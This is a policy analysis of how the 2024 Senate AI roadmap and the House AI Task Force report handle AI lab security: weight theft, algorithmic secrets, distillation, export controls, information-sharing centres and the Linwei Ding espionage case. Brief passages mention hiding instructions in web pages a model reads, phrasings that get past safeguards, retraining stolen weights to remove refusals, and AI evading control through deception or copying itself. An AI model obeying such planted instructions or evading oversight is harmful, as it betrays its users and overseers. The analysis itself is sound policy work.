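# AI lab security in the 2024 Senate AI roadmap and the House AI Task Force report

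## The two documents and what there was to protect

In 2024 two bipartisan groups in the US Congress published broad plans for artificial intelligence policy. A Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, released the first on 15 May. A House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu released the second on 17 December. Together the two documents cover research funding, elections, copyright, health care, farming and many other subjects.

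By the time the two groups wrote Congress's two broadest AI plans, security officials had a more specific worry, the theft of frontier models. RAND, a research organisation, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models that exist when its developer builds it. In 2023 Paul Nakasone, who then ran the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace, both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal the models of leading AI companies. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that the government had already briefed leading labs on cybersecurity, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

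### Who wrote the plans, and with what authority

Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young signed the Senate document. Its main title is *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, but almost everyone calls it the roadmap, a word from its subtitle. The recommendations take up 16 of its 31 pages. Most of the rest lists the people the senators consulted and summarises what they discussed.

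The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group began its consultation with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, including the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. It then held nine closed-format "AI Insight Forums" between September and December, which senators moderated. More than 150 experts took part, including chief executives, academics, union leaders and civil rights lawyers. The last two forums, both on 6 December, covered AI risks and national security, and some participants also submitted written statements. By Schumer's count, more than 70 senators attended at least one forum.

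The roadmap had no legal force. The four senators said they aimed to complement the ordinary work of the committees. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer said, "It's the committees that do the legislating." *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that he had told a conference earlier in May that the Senate would not wait for one comprehensive plan and that different committees would turn parts of the roadmap into bills.

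The House took a more conventional route than the Senate. On 20 February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a task force of 24 members, twelve from each party, drawn from the committees with a stake in AI. Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired it, and Lieu, a California Democrat who had studied computer science, co-chaired it. The leaders asked for guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", but not bills. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted at the time that the group would not write legislation.

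The task force consulted more than 100 people over most of a year. Its report is far longer than the roadmap, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives its length as 253 pages. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 273, presumably because that figure includes the front and back matter. The members adopted principles that included an incremental approach and a preference for regulating AI sector by sector, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*, a summary by an association of computing researchers. The members called the report "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress" and offered it as a tool for judging later proposals.

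Both documents are advice to committees, so their wording matters more than usual. A committee has very little to work from if a recommendation is vague, whereas a vague statute is still binding, and agencies and courts can fill in the rest.

### What a thief could take

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who then has the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model without its developer's help. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

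Model weights are attractive to thieves because someone else has already paid to develop them. RAND wrote in a 2024 study of how to protect weights that they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and that an attacker who obtains them has "direct access to the crown jewels" of a developer's work. Weights are also easy to carry, since a trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

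A developer cannot recover stolen weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for some time. It can close the account of a paying customer who misuses a model, but it cannot shut off a copy running on someone else's machines. Whoever holds that copy can duplicate it, pass it on, and retrain the model to drop the refusals and filters the developer built in. Even a government that found the thief and seized the computers could not be sure that no other copies remained. The developer also cannot make stolen weights useless, as it could a leaked password by changing it. It can train a better model, which makes the stolen one less valuable over time, but the thief keeps the abilities the stolen model already provides.

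Besides model weights, AI labs have algorithmic secrets worth stealing. These are unpublished training methods and designs that would help a rival build a comparable model, such as how to mix the data, how to keep a huge training run stable, and which promising ideas failed. Unlike stolen weights, which give a rival one model, these secrets would also help it build the next one. They are also harder to guard. A company can restrict access to the weights to a handful of people and watch for large transfers out of its network. It cannot protect ideas this way, because its researchers need to discuss them every day and will remember them when they leave the building.

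AI lab security means protecting an AI developer's weights, methods, people and computers against theft, espionage and sabotage. It also covers training data, which may be expensive, private or both, and which an attacker may want to corrupt rather than copy. The chips and the buildings that house them are valuable and open to sabotage. They also give an attacker a way to reach the weights, which have to sit in the memory of the machines that run the model.

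### Four things that people call AI security

People use "AI security" (or "cybersecurity", in a passage about AI) to mean at least four different things, so readers of policy documents can easily mistake a recommendation about one for a recommendation about another.

In the case described above, someone steals weights or algorithmic secrets from a developer, either an outsider who breaks into the company's systems or an insider who leaves with a copy. The developer defends itself with access controls, staff vetting, isolated computers and guards.

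Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which requires no break-in. A rival opens ordinary customer accounts, sends the target model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The weights never leave the developer's servers. The resulting imitation is good where the questions were plentiful and probably worse elsewhere. A company with perfectly secured weights could still lose a good part of its lead this way, because securing weights doesn't prevent distillation. The defences against it are checking who customers are, spotting suspicious patterns of use, and limiting how much each customer can ask.

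Tampering with a deployed model is about control over what the model does, and secrecy hardly comes into it. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, or find a phrasing that gets past its safeguards, or alter the model that a hospital or an agency has installed. The victim is often the user, and the developer may lose nothing that it was trying to keep secret. (Sabotage inside the developer's own buildings, such as corrupting a model during training, is a close relative, but there the burden falls on the lab's security again.)

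In cyber operations, AI models are tools used on other people's computers. Attackers can use them to find and exploit flaws in software, and defenders can use them to repair those flaws. Official language can blur the difference between this use of AI and the protection of the models themselves. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has a section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", which A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* describes as centering on a process for giving the government early access to frontier models. The same section calls for classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Such tests measure what a model could do to a network, not how hard it would be to steal the model.

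The four do affect one another. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if stolen, partly because it can help the thieves steal the next one. But progress on one of the four can leave the others unchanged.

### The federal baseline in early 2024

When the senators were writing, the federal government had two main instruments that dealt with the protection of weights. One was a promise and the other was a duty to report. (Stealing trade secrets was already a federal crime, but that law is chiefly concerned with punishing the thief.)

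Seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as listed in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, and the third is to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

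The list is sensible and more concrete than much of what came later, but it has large gaps. The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any released by mid-2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the weights of the best models on the market when they were announced. The insider programme only has to match the protection each company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with lax security could comply without improving it. The text mentions cyber and insider threats but does not specify which attacker the safeguards should stop, although a curious employee and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences. RAND's later scale of security levels starts from this distinction. The third commitment also comes with no outside inspection and no penalty. The White House presented the package as "only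 a first step" towards binding obligations.

The same document covers three of the four categories, omitting only distillation. Theft appears in the third commitment and tampering in the fourth, under which companies offer rewards to outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. The use of AI in cyber operations appears in the first, which has companies test whether a model can help find and exploit software flaws, and in the eighth, which counts "combating cyber threats" among the good uses of AI.

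The duty to report came three months later, in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards for users. This makes sense if the concern is theft, because a thief can train the safeguards away.

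The order required companies to report who owned and possessed the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". They also had to describe how they protected the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. Protecting integrity means preventing interference with training, which doesn't cover a spy who copies the training methods without changing anything. The order therefore explicitly covered weights and sabotage, but not algorithmic secrets or distillation.

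Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second also had to report. A cluster running at that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum, so about a month is more realistic.

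The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, collected this information. It sent its first survey on 26 January 2024, according to a note by the law firm Covington & Burling. The survey was mandatory and went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning such models, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). In September BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The Department of Commerce (2024) expected to keep updating the technical conditions as AI advanced.

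Section 4.2 of the order required companies to describe their protections but set no minimum standard for them. A company that kept its weights on a poorly guarded server and truthfully said so would have complied. The government would have learned something useful and could have privately pressed the company to improve. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a law firm's summary, presents the proposed rule as a means of getting adequate safeguards against theft by foreign adversaries, which may well have been the hope.

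Companies' duty to report how they guard their model weights ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The order was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked together, as listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section of the revoking order cites diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the burden of regulation. It does not mention AI, so the revocation came with no stated argument against the duty. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* says the revocation ended the order's testing and reporting requirements in general. The rule that BIS had proposed four months earlier also lost the order it relied on.

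The senators published their roadmap less than four months after the first BIS survey, when they could reasonably assume that the executive branch would keep gathering facts about lab security. The House task force published its report 34 days before the revocation, when, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted, Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, so if Congress wanted the reporting duty to outlive Biden's term, it had to write the duty into a statute.

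## What experts told Congress before the roadmap

By May 2024 the four senators could have drawn on several proposals for protecting AI labs, but few came from the two forums best placed to produce them. Those forums, both held on 6 December 2023, had 17 participants on AI risks and 21 on national security, as listed in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Written statements from eleven of these 38 people express many worries about China and dangerous models, but only one person wrote plainly, in a footnote, that AI companies could not protect their systems from a determined government. The other 27 may have raised theft in writing or at the forums, but the eleven include representatives of both leading AI labs at the risk forum and two specialists in how China acquires foreign technology.

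### A request for mandatory standards

The most direct request had come six weeks earlier, at the forum on innovation, from Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The non-profit is best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) asked the federal government to "mandate rigorous cybersecurity standards" for developers of advanced AI. He wanted to protect American intellectual property and to stop others from using the country's most powerful AI systems against it. To help enforce the standards, he proposed that companies be required to register when they bought or leased large amounts of computing hardware and when they began a large training run.

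Tegmark also proposed requiring a licence to deploy highly capable models. Independent auditors would examine a developer's security before training began, and the licence could limit who had access to the weights and whether the developer could publish them. He worried about publication because it cannot be undone, and the same concern applies to theft.

A committee could have started drafting from Tegmark's proposal. He said which companies the security standards would cover, that compliance would be compulsory, and how the government would find those companies. He didn't say what the standards would require or which attackers they should stop. The rest of his list, which included a new federal regulator and legal liability for developers, was probably a bigger obstacle, but the senators could have taken up a security standard without it. Their summary of the forum mentions research funding,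 immigration and the danger of "regulatory roadblocks", but not cybersecurity.

### Theft and espionage in the December statements

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit. MIRI thinks that smarter-than-human AI will most likely cause human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement* that nobody should build such systems until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and developers can keep the systems away from "malicious or incautious actors". In a footnote to that passage, he reported that AI executives had admitted they were "currently unable to secure AI systems from highly motivated state actors", linking to an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a RAND working paper.

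If the claim in Bourgon's footnote was right, a government that wanted an American frontier model badly enough could probably get one, and the US lead over China was less secure than it looked. Yet Bourgon did not ask Congress to improve security at the labs. His requests included a federal office with the power to license frontier development, a registry of advanced chips, and more money for enforcing export controls. This is consistent with MIRI's position, since better security matters less if nobody should be building the most dangerous systems. But for a senator who didn't share MIRI's fear of extinction, the footnote may have been the most useful part of the statement.

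Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, discussed theft more briefly. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) listed a mistaken "leak into the hands of bad actors" among the events that could leave democracies defenceless. He wrote that governments know where uranium is and should also know where very advanced models are, so he wanted developers to register these models and governments to monitor them. A register would help investigators after a theft but do little to prevent one, because it doesn't oblige anybody to guard the weights better.

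Bengio also proposed several publicly funded non-profit labs in different democracies. They would share information so that the others could respond if one lab's AI fell into the wrong hands or escaped control. He did not discuss the trade-off that each extra lab is another place for a spy to break into. But he gave a good reason to take theft seriously, noting that people had needed only a little effort and a few hundred dollars to remove the safety protections from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released.

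The two China specialists wrote more about espionage, but neither asked for anything that would have protected an AI company's servers. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, both formerly of the CIA, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Chang attended the risk forum. In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), they wrote that China can "beg, borrow, and steal" what it needs, and that a state-run effort to close the gap in AI was using decades-old Chinese methods. They considered the problem so familiar that it "needs no elaboration".

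They wanted a national centre to follow Chinese AI through public sources. They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts with the language skills for this work, while China had about 100,000 specialists monitoring foreign science. Such a centre might have shown which American technology Chinese institutions were most eager to obtain and so helped a lab decide what to protect first, though the lab would still have been responsible for protecting it.

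Anna Puglisi of Georgetown, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, described China's methods of acquiring technology to the national security forum. Her *Written Statement for Senate AI Insight Forum* (Puglisi, 2023) focused on "non-traditional collectors", the scientists, students and businesspeople who pick up technology through their ordinary work. Chinese government talent programmes recruit such people for their expertise. Puglisi warned that American counterintelligence would fail if it limited itself to its traditional focus on intelligence officers, military uses and illegal acts.

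Puglisi proposed conventional research security measures. Institutions would report money from the Chinese government and participation in talent programmes, Chinese access to American facilities and data would depend on reciprocity, and future funding programmes would include security from the beginning. These measures suit universities, which depend heavily on federal grants, but conditions on grants would hardly affect frontier AI companies, which get most of their money from investors and customers. Puglisi also argued that excluding foreign-born scientists would only benefit China, a caution that applies to any scheme for vetting lab staff.

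### What the AI companies asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI had valuable model weights to protect, but they did not ask Congress for help with this in their statements for the risk forum. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan (2023) described the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires stricter "safety, security, and operational standards" for models that could do more catastrophic harm, and Anthropic must pause training if it cannot meet them. The policy's text includes measures against the theft of weights, but Kaplan mentioned neither theft nor weights in his statement. He did hope that such policies would serve as a prototype for regulation.

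*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) similarly describes a framework, still in development, under which certain levels of risk would trigger changes to the company's security. Mądry's list of catastrophic risks also includes cybersecurity, but there it means the damage a model could help someone do to other people's computers.

This is hard to interpret, because the forum was about catastrophe in general, the statements were short, and a company has reasons not to advertise its weak points. But Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. On 25 July 2023, Amodei told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States needed to secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models stored on the servers of companies like his own.

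### Statements on other subjects

Most of the remaining statements were about how to make AI safe or how to get the armed forces to use it. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell wanted developers to prove before release that their systems would not do certain unacceptable things, such as copying themselves or revealing classified information. Preventing a model from revealing secrets is a different problem from preventing someone from stealing the model. In *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen*, Allen made four requests, all intended to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Brandon Tseng, president of the military drone company Shield AI, asked for regulatory waivers and stable funding, among other things, in *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023).

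Charles McMillan, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, drew on the early nuclear era mainly for its methods of oversight rather than its secrecy. In *AI an Essential National Security Asset*, McMillan (2023) suggested that Congress consider something like its old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both chambers and both parties.

In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, estimated that cheaper, often openly available models were eighteen months to two years behind the frontier. He did not discuss theft from labs either, but his estimate implies that a thief who took a frontier model would get its abilities up to two years before someone who waited for a free equivalent. I don't think this is a very good reason to worry less about lab security, because two years is a long time in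 a military competition, and a thief could use that time to build something better.

### How the senators summarised the two forums

The roadmap's appendix summarizes each forum in one paragraph. In the paragraph on AI risks, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group reported wide disagreement about catastrophe and broad agreement that managing risk would take more research and collaboration. In the paragraph on national security, the senators reported a consensus that the United States must stay ahead of its adversaries, which would require heavy investment and a Pentagon with good access to AI. They wrote that China was investing heavily and "aggressively pursuing advances in AI capacity and resources". Neither paragraph mentions theft or the security of AI labs, even though Puglisi's statement was largely about how China obtains technology from others. The word "cyber" appears as an area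 for AI to supercharge. The only reference to protecting American companies' intellectual property is in the summary of the seventh forum, which dealt with copyright.

Schumer's remarks that day had a similar emphasis. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), his first two points of consensus from the national security forum were the advantage of US leadership in AI and the need to fund the defence AI industry. He told reporters afterwards that China was the only country that "would compete with the U.S." on AI, according to FedScoop. Wanting to stay ahead of China is a good reason to stop it from copying US work, but Schumer's first two points led to a call for funding.

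These summaries are better evidence of what the senators thought worth recording than of what they heard, because a paragraph can't include everything that 17 or 21 people said. The senators had also attended a classified briefing on AI that summer, which may well have covered theft.

### Two studies and a criminal case

The second link in Bourgon's footnote led to the interim report of RAND's study on securing model weights. That report surveyed the ways attackers might steal weights and considered attackers ranging from amateurs to well-funded states. RAND published the final report about two weeks after the roadmap.

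For the second study, the State Department commissioned a small company, Gladstone AI, to assess the risks of advanced AI. In March 2024 Gladstone published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan based on conversations with more than 200 people. Some of them worked at frontier labs and said privately that their employers' security would not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Their opinions were anonymous and outsiders could not check them, but they agreed with what Bourgon had reported from executives.

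Gladstone proposed interim safeguards for AI developers, tighter control of the supply of advanced chips, and eventually a regulator that would license the training of powerful models. It also said the government should urgently consider outlawing the publication of such models' weights. The State Department did not endorse the plan, and the plan's more drastic measures had little chance in Congress. As with Tegmark's list, though, the senators could have taken up the concern about lab security without adopting the licensing proposal.

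On 6 March 2024, ten weeks before the roadmap, the Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing trade secrets about AI. Prosecutors alleged that over about a year, starting in May 2022, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. They said he copied material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, according to the indictment, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. While he was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as if he was working there.

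The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as a supercomputer, but did not contain a model's weights. The best-known theft from an American AI developer therefore involved the know-how for building and running the machines, while the safeguards that companies had promised the White House in 2023 were specifically for weights. An insider took the files, so a firewall against outside hackers would not have stopped the theft.

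Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The evidence included his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, similar to the recruitment Puglisi had described to the senators while Ding still worked at Google. That April a former CIA officer told the Senate Judiciary Committee about a Google engineer, evidently Ding, who had stolen AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'*.

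## What the Senate roadmap said about security, May 2024

The four senators published their roadmap ten weeks after prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, but its 31 pages do not contain the terms "model weights", "theft", "steal", "espionage", "sabotage" or "distillation". Its closest reference to weights is a remark that some experts would regulate models by their "number of model parameters", a measure of size. The word "cybersecurity" occurs only in passages about elections.

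The senators did write about security in other terms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) counted more than 80 recommendations in the roadmap. Thirteen passages bear either on one of the four kinds of AI security or on keeping American technology from foreign rivals, if three lines about research money count as one. (This leaves out election security, personal data and security clearances.)

| Subject of the passage | What the senators asked for | Who should act | Kind of security |
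|---|---|---|---|
| Research on secure AI, software and hardware | Funding | Appropriators | Mostly tampering |
| Staff and computers for BIS | Funding | Appropriators | Theft, indirectly |
| Standards for AI in critical infrastructure | "develop legislation" | Committees | Tampering |
| Rules on AI risk that protect "proprietary information" | "consider" | Committees | Company secrets in official hands |
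| "Physical and cyber security standards" | "support efforts" | Committees | Probably lab security |
| An ISAC for AI | "explore whether there is a need" | Committees | Unclear |
| AI in US cyber capabilities | "develop legislation" | Committees | Cyber operations |
| Models that leak classified information | "work with" developers | Intelligence, defence and energy officials | Closest to tampering |
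| New export-control powers, on-chip security | "investigate whether there is a need" | Committees | Theft, indirectly |
| Export controls on powerful AI | "develop a framework" | Committees | Theft, indirectly |
| Classifying powerful AI | "develop a framework" | Committees | Lab security |
| International research institutes | "develop legislation" | Committees | Lab security, at the institutes |
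| Forced technology transfer | "work with the executive branch" | Committees | None of the four |

Most of these requests begin with some form of "encourages the relevant committees to", so the verb that follows shows how much the senators wanted. In three passages, they asked committees to develop legislation, on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, its use in cyber operations, and research partnerships with allies. None of the three would require an AI company to guard its weights. Congress would also have to pass a law to provide the money in the first two rows, but that law would fund work without setting a security rule.

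The senators urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers computing power and data, and cited it by number. They were less specific about security. Outside the funding chapter, none of the security passages names a bill.

The senators hoped to enact several "base hits", or single-issue bills, that year, according to a law firm's summary, *Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap* (Stimers, Wooten and Serafino, 2024). A committee that wanted to write such a bill on lab security would have had to work out most of its content itself. Frazier (2024) reports in *The Road to Regulating AI* that critics complained that the roadmap as a whole lacked detail.

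### Security standards and company secrets

The roadmap comes closest to discussing lab security at the end of a list of testing methods. In the chapter on AI risks, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group asked committees to support developing and standardising ways to test and evaluate risk. The examples were red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), sandboxes and testbeds (controlled places to try it out), auditing standards and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), "as well as physical and cyber security standards".

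The word "physical" suggests that the senators had developers' buildings and machines in mind, since testing a chatbot doesn't require physical security. But they didn't specify who would follow the standards, what the standards would protect or which attackers they should stop. A committee could have cited the phrase to support a demanding code for labs with frontier models, or a short checklist for every company that sells AI software. Tegmark had asked for mandatory standards at the innovation forum, and the phrase was the closest the senators came to acting on his request.

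The roadmap did suggest using federal procurement to give the standards some force. Federal agencies generally may use a cloud service only after it passes a security assessment under a programme called FedRAMP. A similar condition could have applied to any AI lab that wanted government customers, without a new regulator. But it would probably have left a gap, because such an assessment covers the service an agency buys, while a lab's most valuable weights may belong to a model it is still training and doesn't yet sell.

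The senators' one direct request to developers in the risk chapter was to test their systems in detail and not release any that fail industry standards. This request has a similar limit, because a thief can take a model before its release, or one that its developer has decided never to release.

In the same chapter, the senators ask committees to consider a "risk regime" that "protects proprietary information". They were probably reassuring companies about regulation rather than addressing espionage, since the other features on their list were a focus on what AI systems can do and room for continued innovation. A regulator that collects test results and technical details could leak them, or a rival could get them through a public records request. Such leaks would also be a security problem, because a government file describing several labs' models and defences would interest a foreign intelligence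 service. But protecting the government's copies would not make the originals at the labs any safer.

### An information-sharing centre for AI

The senators also asked committees to explore whether the country needed an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) for AI. ISACs date from a presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up a body to share information about threats, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The infrastructure's owners and operators run the ISACs, usually as non-profits. Most ISACs can take reports and send warnings at any hour.

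An AI-ISAC might help labs defend against espionage by sharing evidence of attacks. For example, one lab might discover that someone posing as a recruiter has sent its engineers a file that gives the sender access to the company's network. The lab would report the sender's address, the file's digital fingerprint and the server that the file contacts. Analysts at the ISAC would remove anything that identifies the victim and pass the rest to the other labs, which would search their own records for the same traces. One of them might find an intruder who has been in its network for weeks. Government agencies can send warnings through the same channel.

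This helps most against an attacker who tries the same tools on several labs, as a foreign intelligence service seeking a frontier model might well do. It helps less against an attack designed for a single company, and very little against an insider. Ding, for example, already worked at Google, so there was no hostile server to report. An ISAC could at most have described his method to other companies after Google noticed it. Membership also doesn't oblige a lab with weak defences to improve them.

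It isn't clear that the senators had any of this in mind. They described the centre as "an interface between commercial AI entities and the federal government" that would support "monitoring of AI risks". A centre could fit that description by collecting companies' reports on dangerous model capabilities, without warning a lab about a break-in.

Legal protection also matters, because companies worry about lawsuits when they exchange information with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The act was in force when the senators wrote the roadmap, but they did not mention it. It lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods.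 The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The act may also be poorly suited to distillation. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that its definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires but that Congress should add distillation attacks. To spot distillation, labs would share data on suspicious customers and how they use the labs' products. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. This has made AI companies cautious, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from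 the national security think tank FDD.

The Trump administration took up the idea of an AI-ISAC in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run one, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The centre would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so its members would include many users of AI as well as developers. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the department's cybersecurity agency, said he knew of no launch date and called the plan "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

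By then the largest labs had their own channel for sharing security information, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, ten months after the roadmap, the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models" among the threats. The agreement is much closer to counter-espionage than the senators' wording, but developers that haven't joined get no warnings through it. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Forum against Chinese distillation, FDD reported. In September 2026 a federal advisory also recommended that model providers share information about distillation, according to AFCEA, an association for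 military communications and intelligence.

So it was fair for the senators to ask whether a new centre was needed, and people who run the existing channels have mostly answered no. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that strengthening those channels would be faster than creating new institutions. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own ISAC, made a similar case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Both organisations have an interest in that answer, but they are probably right about speed, since the government had little to show seven months after the Action Plan.

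In July 2026 the White House launched a group of AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks. Its members share information about software flaws that AI systems have found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This work uses AI for cyber defense and is separate from protecting the labs' own model weights.

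### What export controls could do about theft

In the national security chapter, the senators asked committees for a framework to determine "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems". An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people without a licence. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

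Export controls on model weights could make theft a little harder, though they would not stop a break-in, since a thief would not apply for a licence. A company that handles controlled technology has to know who can see it and where the copies are, which encourages it to keep access lists and logs that also help catch intruders. Prosecutors could bring another charge against an insider who sent weights abroad. A developer could no longer choose to store its best model in a risky foreign data centre, where local staff or the local government might copy it.

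A control on weights alone would probably not cover distillation, which involves no export of weights. To cover it, the government would have to restrict remote access as well. Published models are also difficult to cover, since US export rules generally exempt information that is already public. The senators separately asked committees to investigate the policy implications of open and closed releases.

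Export controls on AI would also burden the labs, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals and a lab might need a licence before some of them could work on a controlled model. Puglisi's warning about excluding foreign-born scientists applies here, though a licensing system, unlike a ban, could be selective.

The senators wrote that BIS already had "broad and exclusive authority" over exports of critical technologies, including software. If so, the framework would mainly have helped BIS decide when to use that authority. The senators also encouraged committees to make sure that BIS managed these technologies "proactively", and wanted to give it better computers, modern data analysis software and enough staff to act promptly.

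The request for BIS funding is one of the more practical items in the roadmap, even though the senators gave no figure. An appropriations committee knows how to fund an agency, and export controls depend heavily on having people to check licences and trace shipments. The senators said the money was for compliance with those controls. Four months earlier, BIS had also started asking AI developers how they protected their weights. Extra analysts could have helped it interpret the answers, but the senators did not mention that work.

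### Security features on chips

In the passage on BIS, the senators also asked committees to investigate whether AI required new legal authorities and whether it was feasible to build "on-chip security mechanisms" into the most advanced AI chips. They did not specify a mechanism, and engineers use the phrase for several quite different things.

One type of mechanism checks a chip's location. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign replies to a trusted server. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signed reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server's question, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Another type lets the chip run at full speed only while it has a recent permit from the manufacturer, which can stop renewing permits for smuggled chips.

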